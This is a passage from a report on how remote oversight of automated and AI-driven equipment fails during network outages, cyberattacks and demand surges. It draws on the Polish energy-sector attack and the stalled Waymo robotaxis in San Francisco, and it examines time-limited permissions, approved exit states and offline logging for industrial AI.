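| | Lost channel | Hijacked channel |
|---|---|---|
| Commands reaching the site | None | Commands that may look genuine |
| What off-site staff notice | Missing data | Possibly nothing, until they check the site or an independent sensor |
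| Response to a lost signal | Can move the site to a safe state | Doesn't start, because the signal is still there |
| Main protection | Equipment that can run or stop by itself | Local limits that no remote command can override |

An attacker with enough access can choose whether to cut communication with a site or give it harmful commands. CERT Polska warned that the attackers' access to the wind and solar farms could have let them disrupt generation as well as communication. At the smaller heat and power plant, the intruder did give harmful commands.

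A local limit works best if it depends on conditions at the site. Suppose the river below a dam can safely carry 3,000 litres a second. A controller at the dam, with its own river gauge, could let a remote operator choose any valve opening that keeps the river's total flow within that limit. On a dry day the operator could open the valve fully. After heavy rain, with 2,800 litres a second already in the river, the controller would allow only 200 more. It could also enforce a minimum flow, so an intruder could not dry out the river by closing the valve.

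Such limits can also block a legitimate operator. If the lake is about to overflow the dam, releasing too much water into the river may be the lesser danger, but a fixed limit would prevent that release. A spillway would let the excess out without any command. Without one, the controller needs a second rule based on the lake's level, and engineers have to decide in advance which danger takes priority.

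The limits also need protection from remote changes, as the 2017 attack on safety controllers in Saudi Arabia showed. Requiring someone to be at the site to change a limit should cause little inconvenience, because limits should change much less often than routine settings.

Even a well-protected limit can't stop an intruder from misusing ordinary commands. Stopping a turbine is normally safe, so a plant would not want to block that command, but in a cold winter an intruder could use it to cut off people's heating. The site therefore also needs a way to disconnect the remote channel and restart the equipment without it.

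### Official advice on running in isolation

In October 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cybersecurity and signals intelligence agency, advised operators of essential services to make sure they can isolate their vital control systems from the internet and all other networks for three months while maintaining critical services. It also advised them to be ready to rebuild those systems completely from tested offline backups. The equivalent US agency, CISA, tells operators to plan for isolated operation "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive. It wants them to assume that in a conflict their outside connections will be unreliable and attackers will already have some access to the control network.

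More detailed advice followed in July 2026. Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on isolating vital systems* lists agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States as partners. The guidance, published by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), recommends disconnecting in stages as the threat grows, and deciding beforehand what will trigger each stage. Its example is an imaginary electricity transmission company, which would:

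1. block access to control systems by staff working remotely;
2. block remote access from the company's own premises;
3. cut all connections between control systems and other networks, such as office systems;
4. cut the less important connections to other control networks;
5. isolate the vital systems completely.

Companies may choose to stop at an early stage, but they must be able to reach the last one. The guidance recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems, since a test of one system may miss something it shares with another. For example, a control system might need an office server to check passwords or set its clock. Backup generators and cooling must not depend on outside networks either.

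Three months of isolation is much harder for a wind farm than for a plant with a permanent crew. Keeping one person on duty around the clock at each of 30 substations would take at least 150 employees, at five per post. The agencies accept that complete isolation may not be feasible for scattered sites. They recommend strong encryption where such sites have to use another company's network, and an emergency plan for losing the connection. CERT Polska advises plants that can't check the security of a private mobile network to trust it no more than the internet.

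The attackers had in effect forced part of this isolation on the Polish farms without warning. Planned isolation would give a grid company time to agree on output limits with each farm and send staff to the most important substations.

### What an isolated site loses

Isolation also creates safety risks. The July guidance warns that isolated systems may miss security updates and that people off site will see less of what is happening there. Staff may have to do normally automated tasks by hand, including coordinating with other utilities and grid dispatchers. They may also have to bring in data on USB drives or similar media, which can introduce malware.

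The smaller Polish plant shows the value of outside help. Contractors were doing maintenance that morning, and the staff assumed one of them had made a mistake. They reported the outage to CERT Polska only for information. CERT Polska knew of similar events elsewhere that day and treated the outage as a possible attack, which its investigation later confirmed. The staff had restored the equipment quickly without knowing why it had stopped. The intruder remained in the network until about 10.10 am, more than two and a half hours after the repairs began, and might have been able to stop the turbine again.

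Resetting the controllers also erased records that could have helped the investigators. An expert on the telephone might have suggested saving the records first, although restoring the plant on a winter morning was a reasonable priority. CERT Polska took more than three months to reconstruct the attack, which involved equipment at a wind farm as well as at the plant, and the plant's staff could hardly have done this alone.

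A site can stop accepting outside commands without cutting off all contact. The July guidance allows for data diodes during isolation, which could let a grid company keep receiving readings from a wind farm after the farm stops accepting its commands. According to the guidance, a badly installed diode can itself disrupt operations. Outside experts also can't work on a site's systems through a diode that only sends data out, though staff could still get advice by telephone or from a visiting specialist. The guidance warns that a campaign against many sites would leave them competing for the same specialists. A plant that expects to run in isolation for three months therefore needs people on its own staff who can rebuild its controllers.

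## Robotaxis waiting for remote staff in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, an ordinary power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and many driverless taxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, sent requests for confirmation to the same few remote staff at about the same time. Some taxis stood in the road until an answer came. A taxi service differs from a factory, but this is a well-documented case of many autonomous machines needing remote approval at once. Plants hit by a coordinated cyberattack may similarly compete for specialists.

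### The evening of 20 December

A fire at an electricity substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The utility, PG&E, said the significant outage began at 1.09 pm, according to Smart Cities Dive. The times below come from a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) and from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which also gives the views of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

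| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first traffic lights fail |
| 2.20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests to remote staff rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5.14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
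| 5.32 pm | Firefighters set out for another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| About 5.55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and begins parking or recalling the cars |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the most reports about driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 pm on the day of the blackout, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though Waymo cautions that this total includes stops for reasons other than the blackout, such as ordinary congestion. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Waymo resumed most of its service the next day.

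The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport. SFMTA believes the true number was much higher, because its staff prioritized running the service over writing reports. Waymo says its cars had no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours. A car was already in the firefighters' way at 2.20 pm, but the city's account does not explain why it had stopped.

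### Why the cars waited

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But sometimes a car sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and did not move until it had an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and had not yet adapted them to the larger fleet.

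Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that the company says its remote agents advise the cars and do not directly control them. The distinction made little difference at these junctions, because a car that had asked for confirmation stayed where it was until an agent replied. The agents could not steer the car, but in practice they had the power to restart it, which put a human in the loop.

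Emergency workers at the scene also had some authority over the cars, but it was slow to use. San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct a car with hand signals, then speak to the company through a microphone on the outside of the car. If the company's representative can't move the car remotely, the company may release it to the firefighters to drive away. The city recorded at least four incidents in which emergency workers moved cars, while Waymo knew of two.

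In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith asks whether stopping in this way should count as reaching a safe state. Under SAE J3016, a standard that grades driving automation, a level 4 car must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" without human help, while a level 3 car relies on a person to take over. Smith has argued for four years that the standard needs a minimum requirement for that condition. He thinks a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

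His argument is persuasive because the patient waiting for the ambulance was at risk, even though the passengers were probably fairly safe in a stationary car with its hazard lights on. Industrial designers can make the same mistake if they consider only whether a stopped machine will damage itself or hurt the people beside it.

### Slow answers and lost signals

At first, several experts suspected that the power cut had disabled mobile phone masts and left the cars unable to reach remote staff, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A Waymo spokesperson gave this some support in an email quoted in Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*, blaming delays on the scale of the outage and its "impact on local connectivity". Waymo's later explanations mention only the surge in requests.

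Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith considered that the cars might have lost communications or rejected the advice they received, or that the company might have had a poor system for handling more requests than its staff could answer.

The evidence mostly supports the third explanation. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them in total, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. These calls got through, so Waymo was short of people to answer them. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge had slowed both its remote assistance and its hotline. Most of the stopped cars also drove on eventually, which would be hard to explain if they had all lost contact for the evening. Poor coverage may still have delayed some answers, but Waymo has not said how many.

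The two faults need different remedies: a second mobile network for cars that have no signal, and more staff for requests that arrive in a second but then wait half an hour. A backlog can also be harder to detect automatically than a failed link. A timeout can trigger a fallback when the link fails, but during a backlog the link still works, so the timeout never starts. The system therefore needs a second timer that measures how long a request has gone unanswered.

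### Two hundred requests at once

Suppose five remote staff each answer one request a minute. They can handle 300 an hour, well above a normal load of 50. If a power cut makes 200 machines send requests at once, the last one waits 40 minutes. If waiting becomes harmful after 5 minutes, the staff answer only 25 of the 200 requests in time.

The company would need 40 staff to answer all 200 requests within 5 minutes. On a normal day they would be busy about 2% of the time, and people with so little to do tend to miss faults when they occur. Even at ten seconds a request, five people would need nearly 7 minutes, and ten seconds may not be long enough to judge whether a junction is clear.

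In a real blackout, a car that gets through one dark junction may also send another request at the next. Smith warns that sorting and assigning requests poorly could make delays grow far beyond those caused by the staff shortage alone. Some of Waymo's cars were blocking others, so answering requests in the order they arrived might have cleared a car to move while another still blocked its way.

Sorting by urgency works better. If only 20 of the 200 machines are dangerous to leave waiting, five staff can deal with those in 4 minutes and leave the rest until later, but they have to know which 20. In San Francisco, the dispatchers knew which cars were blocking emergency vehicles, but many dispatchers were on hold.

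The same calculation applies in industry. Human approval protects people only where it is safe to wait for it. A brief drop in voltage could stop 200 pumps that one control room supervises, and each might need approval to restart. If a tank would take six hours to overflow without its pump, waiting 40 minutes does no harm. If a pump cools a chemical reaction with a process safety time of 5 minutes, approval would probably come too late.

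### More staff or fewer requests

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That could be plenty if the cars need help at different times. The company has not said how many agents were handling requests from San Francisco during the blackout, and at the March hearing it declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars.

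Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune that Waymo's trouble during the blackout was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began having trouble. Almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, which supports his view. However, the city received most of its reports after the suspension, so stopping new trips did not quickly clear the streets.

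Management and software are harder to separate than Koopman's remark suggests. The cars waited for confirmation by design, and the waiting became dangerous only because the company had too few people to answer. Koopman (2026) frames the question better in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, where he asks whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together.

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and once advised the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require backup staff for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman think companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. This is sensible, because one power cut can produce more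 simultaneous requests from a larger fleet. Relying on backup staff alone would be expensive, though, because the company in the example above would need 35 extra people at their screens almost at once.

Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote staff. It now has an alert for a sudden rise in questions about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, so one decision in an office can replace hundreds of separate approvals. Cars that are told of the blackout "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at a dark light, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

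This moves authority from the remote staff to the cars, and probably would have prevented many of the long stops. But if someone marks a region wrongly, the mistake affects every car there, whereas a wrong answer to one request affects one car. Also, if the power cut disables the phone masts before the information reaches the cars, a car may still stop and send a request that nobody receives. An onboard rule could cover this case, for example by treating several dark traffic signals in a row as a blackout.

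Central control did have one clear advantage that evening, because a single phone call could take the cars off the roads, which would have been impossible with hundreds of independent taxi drivers. Mayor Daniel Lurie called Waymo's chief executive to ask for this, and the company complied.

### What California's regulators did in 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, while the CPUC regulates their passenger service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the rules the DMV adopted in April. Companies must respond to calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. If local officials send a message closing off an emergency area, a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving it. The rules also set standards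 for remote staff and let the DMV restrict fleet size when public safety requires it. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

The 30-second limit addresses the long waits on the hotline. The two-minute limit may be harder to meet in practice, because a company can send the evacuation order on time and still have cars that won't move without confirmation. If each of those cars sends a request, the order makes the queue longer.

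In August the CPUC's staff approved Waymo's expansion into more of California. San Diego's public transport operator had objected, citing the blackout and the danger of cars blocking its trams. The staff replied that road safety was a matter for the DMV. They had asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) found the answer "responsive". The letter makes no finding about why the cars stopped or whether Waymo now has enough staff. In September, Commissioner Matthew Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) proposed changes to how the programme is administered, including permits and airport service. These changes have no legal effect unless the commission approves them.

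San Francisco has asked the state to go further, with compulsory emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet and joint exercises to test them. It also wants to know where each stop happened and how long it lasted, but Waymo treats those details as confidential. During an earlier emergency in June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times without an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

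### What official texts require of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. European law does not generally require a person to approve each action of an industrial AI system.

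In this report's terms, that is mostly human supervision. The main exception is identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under the Act, overseers should also guard against relying too much on the system, and a separate article requires the company using it to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

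Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require the overseer to be on site, but if a remote overseer's stop button works over a network, it will fail when the network does. Article 15 partly covers this by requiring high-risk systems to be resilient to faults, possibly through backup or fail-safe plans. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those in energy supply, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

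In December 2025, US, Australian and partner agencies published more practical advice in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and equipment that control physical processes. The agencies strongly advise against letting large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make safety decisions in these settings. They want people to remain responsible for safety and involved in important decisions, and they recommend having a way to bypass the AI and return to conventional or manual control if it fails.

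This guidance is voluntary and doesn't require the responsible person to be on site either. But its fallback advice is hard to follow without some local authority. If the AI and the outside link fail together, a distant operator can't switch the plant to manual control, so someone or something at the site has to do it.

### Decisions that can wait for a person

Human approval works best for decisions that are rare, slow or impossible to undo, such as restarting a pipeline after an unexplained leak alarm. Rare decisions seldom form a queue, and slow ones leave time to telephone the site or check a second instrument. If a mistake would be irreversible, avoiding it may justify an hour's delay.

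A person can also be held responsible for the decision. Investigators can ask why they approved a request, and they may lose their job or licence if they were careless. Knowing this gives them a reason to refuse a doubtful request, even when the company is in a hurry. But holding them responsible is fair only if they had the time, information and power to refuse. A remote agent with a minute for each request and dozens of cars waiting has little time or information. California's new rules direct police notices about a driverless car's traffic violations to the company, which is more reasonable than blaming the agent.

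Remote staff can answer promptly and still be wrong. All the companies that Senator Markey's office (2026) asked about their remote staff claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The office says a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this claim. More time to answer doesn't help if the approver relies on the same mistaken explanation as the person asking, as Enbridge's supervisor did at Marshall.

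Designers also have to decide what a machine does if remote staff don't answer. A car could ask for confirmation before it reaches a dark junction and, if it gets no reply within a minute, turn into a side street or park out of the traffic. If a pump needs approval to restart, a local controller could run a smaller backup pump until approval comes. Staff can then take 40 minutes to reply without putting anyone in danger.

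## Industrial AI that gets its permission to act over a network

Waymo's cars needed their remote staff only when the cars sent a request, but some industrial AI depends on a distant service all the time. The AI runs on a computer beside the machine, while the service holds the rules on what the AI may do, keeps the records of what it did and distributes new versions of the model. Steve Yates argues in his NSPE article that this arrangement leaves the AI ungoverned whenever the connection fails.

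### Yates's argument

Yates reasons roughly as follows:

1. Older controllers kept their rules on site. The PLC on a chemical reactor holds both the control logic and the safety limits, and it can close a valve without contacting anyone.
2. Newer AI systems split these functions. The trained model runs at the machine, but the software that enforces its limits, logs its decisions and distributes updates runs in the cloud.
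3. Links to the cloud fail, and engineers can foresee that they will.
4. The AI keeps running during an outage, so it makes decisions that nothing checks or records.
5. Enforcement, logging and proof must therefore happen at the machine, which exchanges records with the cloud once the link returns.

He accepts the cloud arrangement where a PLC's safety limits still restrict what the AI can do. This would include the vessel on the oil platform, whose pressure trip works whatever the AI does. He is more worried about AI whose decisions go beyond what those limits were designed for, and about industries such as farming and construction that have no equivalent protection.

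The fourth step is the weakest, because a computer at the machine could keep a copy of the latest rules and go on applying them while the link is down. The AI would then be running under old rules, which is a smaller problem than being "ungoverned", though nobody outside could tighten a limit or recall a faulty model until the link came back. Yates says that commercial platforms typically offer local caching or degraded operation during an outage, but he names no product and doesn't estimate how many stop enforcing their rules. AI News' *How disconnected clouds improve AI data governance* says Microsoft already sells a version of its cloud software that enforces policies on the customer's premises while fully offline, but it gives no measured results.

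His accidents don't establish the fourth step either. The truck at Goonyella stopped during the outage and moved when the link returned. His other example is a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, which in October 2023 ran over a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then dragged her underneath it for more than 6 metres as it pulled over to the kerb. The robotaxi was connected throughout, which Yates considers more worrying because a similar system might do worse with no connection. But local enforcement would have helped only if the car had detected the woman, and it had not.

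The argument also applies more to future plants than present ones. Yates cites a Deloitte survey in which 5% of firms said AI in physical machinery was transforming their operations, while 41% expected it to within three years. The IEEE Computer Society describes the path to autonomous control as slow and says most industrial deployments are still at an early stage. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) assessed 324 general-purpose AI models for robots against 149 criteria for industrial use, using a language model to help with the scoring. Even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria.

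### How well the outage examples hold up

Yates points out that many availability contracts don't count outages shorter than 60 seconds. Under such a contract for 99.9% availability, a site could lose its link for 50 seconds every hour, or about 122 hours a year, and the supplier would still meet its target.

He gives two examples of larger failures. In July 2025, he says, a satellite provider's connectivity fell to 16% for 2.5 hours. The provider was Starlink, and his account combines two separate figures. Malik's *Starlink suffers rare global outage as software failure disrupts services worldwide* reports that the monitoring group NetBlocks saw traffic drop to 16% of normal, and that a Starlink executive said the outage lasted about 2.5 hours. Traffic may not have stayed at 16% throughout. ThousandEyes' *Starlink Outage Analysis July 24 2025* found that terminals reconnected gradually and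 in no clear regional pattern. The example is relevant to industry because ABI Research's *When the Sky Went Dark* reports that mining and maritime companies were among those affected.

The other example is the AT&T mobile network outage of February 2024, which the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigated. The Benton Institute's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* confirms that the outage affected more than 125 million devices and that AT&T took at least 12 hours to fully restore service. FirstNet, the network for emergency services, was down for about two hours, which is close to Yates's figure.

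AT&T took close to two hours to reverse the faulty change behind its 12-hour outage, but then so many devices tried to register again that they overwhelmed its systems, according to Fierce Network's *FCC says this is what caused AT&T's big outage in February*. Industrial AI machines that all need a new permission after an outage could create the same kind of backlog.

The cloud service can also fail while the link to it works, and a second satellite dish doesn't help in that case. RCR Wireless used the 2025 failure of Amazon's cloud service, AWS, to argue that industrial sites need computing that runs independently of the cloud.

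### Whether any standard covers the problem

Yates says that no published standard from the IEC or the IEEE, an engineering association, covers the governance of AI that has lost its network connection. In *ARC*, a proposal for authorising robots, Eide and Holt (2026) describe a similar gap. International robot standards cover matters such as collision forces and emergency stops, and the IEEE has projects on measuring what robots and AI agents can do, but Eide and Holt found nothing in them on whether a particular robot may do a particular job at a particular site. They have an interest in this finding because their company, Wybe Labs, is promoting its own scheme to fill the gap.

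Yates's claim seems right if we read it narrowly. IEC 61508, the EU's Machinery Regulation and the IMO's code for autonomous ships all address lost links, but engineers lack an agreed way to recall a trained model from a machine that nobody can reach, and to prove afterwards what that model did.

### Who should write the rules

If the argument succeeds, it shows only that a machine must be able to enforce its rules during an outage. A head office could still write those rules and equipment on site could enforce them, as with a boiler's water limits.

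Alagappan (2026), in *A Governance Model for IoT Data in Global Manufacturing*, proposes this kind of split for factory data. Headquarters sets a few policies that every plant must carry out, and enforcement has to keep working when the network fails. The model excludes safety-critical control, and Alagappan has not tested it. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* lists "governance-heavy" functions among those best suited to the cloud. This seems to contradict Yates's conclusion, but the two are compatible if people write and revise the rules in the cloud and equipment at the site applies them.

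An outside authority is most useful for recalling a faulty model. Suppose a new version makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 machine-days. A site with 5 machines would see one about every 200 days and might dismiss it as a freak event. A supplier monitoring 500 machines would see one every two days and could withdraw the version before most sites had seen the error.

Outsiders can also stop a site that profits from continuing. AmerenUE knew that its level sensors at Taum Sauk were wrong, but put off the repair until spring and kept the reservoir nearly full. If the plant had needed permission from a regulator or insurer, they might have refused to renew that permission until the sensors were fixed. An outside party can have a conflict of interest too, since a supplier may be slow to admit that its model is faulty. It is therefore safer to require both the site and the outside party to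 agree before the AI can run, and to let either of them stop it.

An ordinary recall order can't reach the machine during a network outage. A time-limited permission avoids this problem because it expires unless the authority renews it.

### How a time-limited permission works

Software engineers call such a permission a lease. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes in some detail how one could work for robots. Applied to an AI system that runs the pumps at a waterworks, the steps would be roughly these:

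1. **Issue.** The authority sends the site a permission that names the equipment, the model version, the allowed actions and the duration. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security When Agents Control Physical Systems IAM Becomes Safety Infrastructure* suggests what it might contain for a water plant: keep the reservoir between two levels, never exceed a given pressure, and refer everything else to a person. A general permission to manage the water system could let a compromised AI agent raise the chlorine to toxic levels.
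2. **Local check.** Before a command reaches a pump, a controller on site checks that the permission is still valid and covers that command. The controller is separate from the AI, and nothing the AI produces can extend the permission. It measures the time with a clock that runs steadily whatever the network does.
3. **Renewal.** At short intervals the authority renews the permission, but only after a completed check has shown that the system is working. A regular "alive" signal is not enough, because one part of a program can keep sending it after the part that does the checking has frozen. The controller can also send a fresh challenge each time and accept only a prompt reply to it, so a renewal that was delayed in the network can't revive an old permission.
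4. **Expiry.** If no renewal arrives in time, the controller stops accepting the AI's commands.
5. **Approved exit.** The controller moves the equipment to a condition that engineers chose in advance. It needs its own local authority to do this, since the AI's permission has ended.
6. **Reconciliation.** When the link returns, the authority and the site work out what happened. A pump may have started just before the link failed, with no confirmation getting through. *CP²N²* (2026), a design for managing experimental computers made from physical materials, records such an outcome as unknown until someone or something has established it. Simply repeating the command could be harmful. A laboratory robot that receives the same order twice might move a second vial.
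7. **Renewed admission.** The authority issues a new permission after fresh readings from the site, and the controller rejects any commands left over from the old one. A step like this could have held the truck at Goonyella until the excavator operator was ready.

The off-site party then decides whether the AI may continue. Under this report's test, that party does not have sole authority, because the site can reach a safe state without it.

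The equipment itself has to check that the AI still has permission, because the AI may not have detected that its permission has ended. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in software. A program can freeze, lose its permission while frozen, and then resume where it left off. A command sent before the permission expires can also arrive afterward. The remedy is to number the permissions. If a backup controller has taken over the pumps under permission 8, the pumps' own controller rejects a late command sent under permission 7.

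The expiry of a permission in software doesn't by itself stop a moving machine. *RegenHarness* (2026), a design for software that supervises robots, uses leases to reserve equipment, not as emergency stops. A physical robot must confirm that it has stopped or is holding safely before another program may use it. Waiting for a permission to expire is also too slow in many emergencies. The platform's vessel could burst 30 seconds after its outlet valve stuck, so it would need its pressure trip even if the AI's permission lasted only a minute.

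### How long the permission should last

Consider a site whose link fails 12 times a year. Every outage lasts longer than a minute, two last longer than an hour, and none lasts longer than a day. If the machine stops whenever its permission expires, the choice looks like this:

| Length of permission | Unwanted stops a year | How long a recalled model could run on during an outage |
|---|---|---|
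| One minute | 12 | Up to a minute |
| One hour | 2 | Up to an hour |
| One day | None | Up to a day, or until the link returns |

These figures assume that the site renews its permission so often that almost the full period remains when the link fails. If it renews a one-hour permission only every half hour, as little as 30 minutes may be left, and a 40-minute outage could stop the machine. Frequent renewal is therefore worthwhile even for permissions that last a long time.

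For a single site with random outages, a long permission seems better than a short one. If the 12 outages add up to 14 hours a year, the link is down 0.16% of the time, so the site would be offline for about one in 600 recalls. If the faulty model causes an accident once in 1,000 hours, running it for one more day in that rare case adds an accident risk of about 2.4%. The one-minute permission would avoid that risk but cause 12 stops every year.

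The comparison changes if the fault and the outage have the same cause. An intruder who has tampered with the model may cut the link to prevent a recall, and a long permission then lets the tampered model keep running for a whole day. A short permission can help an attacker who wants to stop the system. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) proposes blocking every action by an AI agent that has been out of contact for a set period. The paper acknowledges that anyone able to jam the network could then halt all the agents in an area, and it recommends having more than one route to the authority. It accepts this loss of service even for agents that control an energy grid. That is hard to justify after the attack in Poland, where the wind and solar farms did more good by continuing to run.

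Part of the difficulty disappears if the process keeps running without the AI when the permission expires. At the waterworks, a conventional controller could keep the reservoir between fixed levels, perhaps using more electricity than the AI would. The site would then have 12 changes of controller a year instead of 12 stops, so it could use a one-minute permission. The official guidance of December 2025 on AI in operational technology recommends a similar return to conventional control if the AI fails. This approach works less well for a robot doing a job that only the AI can do.

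Companies could also set different time limits on permission for different actions. An AI system might have a day's permission to adjust a furnace within a narrow temperature range, but only a minute's permission to move a robot arm near people.

Short permissions also make the issuing service more critical. If the service fails for two minutes, every machine with a one-minute permission stops at every site it serves. When it recovers, all of those machines need new permissions at once. A service that can check 50 requests a second would take nearly 7 minutes to process requests from 20,000 machines. If each request also needed a person's approval, the wait could be far longer, as it was for Waymo's cars. And if intruders take over the issuing service, their renewals will look genuine, so the site still needs physical limits that no permission can widen.

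### Stopping halfway through an action

A robot lifting a heavy casting can't safely abandon the task partway through, as a computer usually can with a calculation. The robot may drop the casting if its motors lose power, and if it freezes, the casting hangs over whatever is below. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, therefore argues that engineers should define approved exit states, the conditions in which a machine may end up after it loses permission.

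The right exit depends on what the machine is doing at that moment. *Physical AI* gives several examples. A moving base may be able to brake, while a loaded gripper may have to keep holding, and a joint that supports weight needs controlled braking instead of a sudden loss of power. Holding a load also heats the motors and uses energy, so it needs a time limit and a plan for putting the load down. BHP's stopped ore train lacked such a plan when its brakes released after an hour. For the robot with the casting, the exits might be:

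| Stage when permission ends | Possible exit |
|---|---|
| Moving with an empty gripper | Brake and stay still |
| Gripping the casting before lifting it | Let go and move back |
| Carrying the casting | Put it down on the nearest approved stand |
| Lowering the casting into place | Finish lowering it, let go and move back |

In every row but the first, the robot makes new movements after its permission has ended. Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes a withdrawn permission from a fault or a hazard. A robot that loses permission may still be working correctly and safely, so it can often finish gently instead of making an abrupt emergency stop, but someone must have approved its last movements beforehand. If the authority withdrew permission because the model mishandles castings, conventional software should control the last movements instead of that model.

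Many plants already have some ways to interrupt an operation. Valves take a preset position when power fails, and two industry standards, PackML for packaging machines and ISA-88 for batch processes, define how equipment can pause or stop. Gill-Lakhowal advises companies to check whether these methods cover every action the AI can take.

Eide and Holt propose one sequence for any exception. The robot secures what it is holding, announces its status, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the person responsible and waits. This order is sensible for a robot with a load. But if the responsible person is off site, the notice can't reach them during a network outage, so the robot would need an alarm that people nearby can hear. Waiting is safe only if the robot can stay where it is until someone comes.

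Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing the exits by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing what the machine does with the approved plan. Random tests can miss a short danger. If a 40-second lift is dangerous for 2 seconds, each test has a 5% chance of hitting that period, and 20 tests will all miss it 36% of the time. Engineers should also test the moments they consider most dangerous, such as when the gripper first takes the weight.

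*Physical AI* adds three tests of the supervising software, in which engineers shut it down, freeze its monitoring while its "alive" signal continues, or cut the network. They can start with a simulated robot and then use the real control electronics, but they need physical trials to find out whether a loaded arm stops as expected, because a simulation may get the gripper's friction wrong.

### Records of what happened offline

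Yates wants a machine to be able to prove what it decided, with what data and model, and under what authority, whether or not it was connected at the time. Storing these records offline is practical. If an AI system makes ten decisions a second and each record takes 500 bytes, a full day offline produces 432 megabytes, which fits easily on a memory card, though video would need far more space. *Physical AI* also warns that detailed recording uses computing capacity, so engineers should check that it doesn't slow the controller.

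The record should be kept on a separate device, because restoring a machine can erase any record stored on it. Staff at the smaller Polish heat and power plant erased useful evidence when they reset their controllers. The record should also be hard to alter without anyone noticing. One common method is to include in each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous entry, so that an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one.

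A log can prove that an AI system had permission to open a valve without showing that opening it was wise. Records of robot assessments have a similar limit. Eide and Holt suggest storing fingerprints of these assessments on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is difficult to rewrite. They acknowledge that the fingerprints would show that an assessment existed at a certain time and had not changed since, but not that the assessor was competent.

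The Cruise accident also shows the limits of local records. According to Yates, the company omitted the dragging from its report to the US road safety regulator, although the system had recorded it. Cruise later faced a criminal charge and paid a $500,000 fine. Better logging in the car would not have helped, because the company controlled the log and decided what to report. This is a good reason to send a copy of the log to someone outside the company as soon as the link returns.

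### Proposals and measured results

Most of the 2026 designs are proposals, and they address different parts of the problem.

| Design | Main idea | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *Physical AI* | Permission expires at the robot, which then follows a local fallback | A design with illustrative values |
| *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* | All actions stop after a set time without contact | A proposed architecture |
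| Eide and Holt | Each permission covers one robot, one type of task and one site | A proposal, not yet validated |
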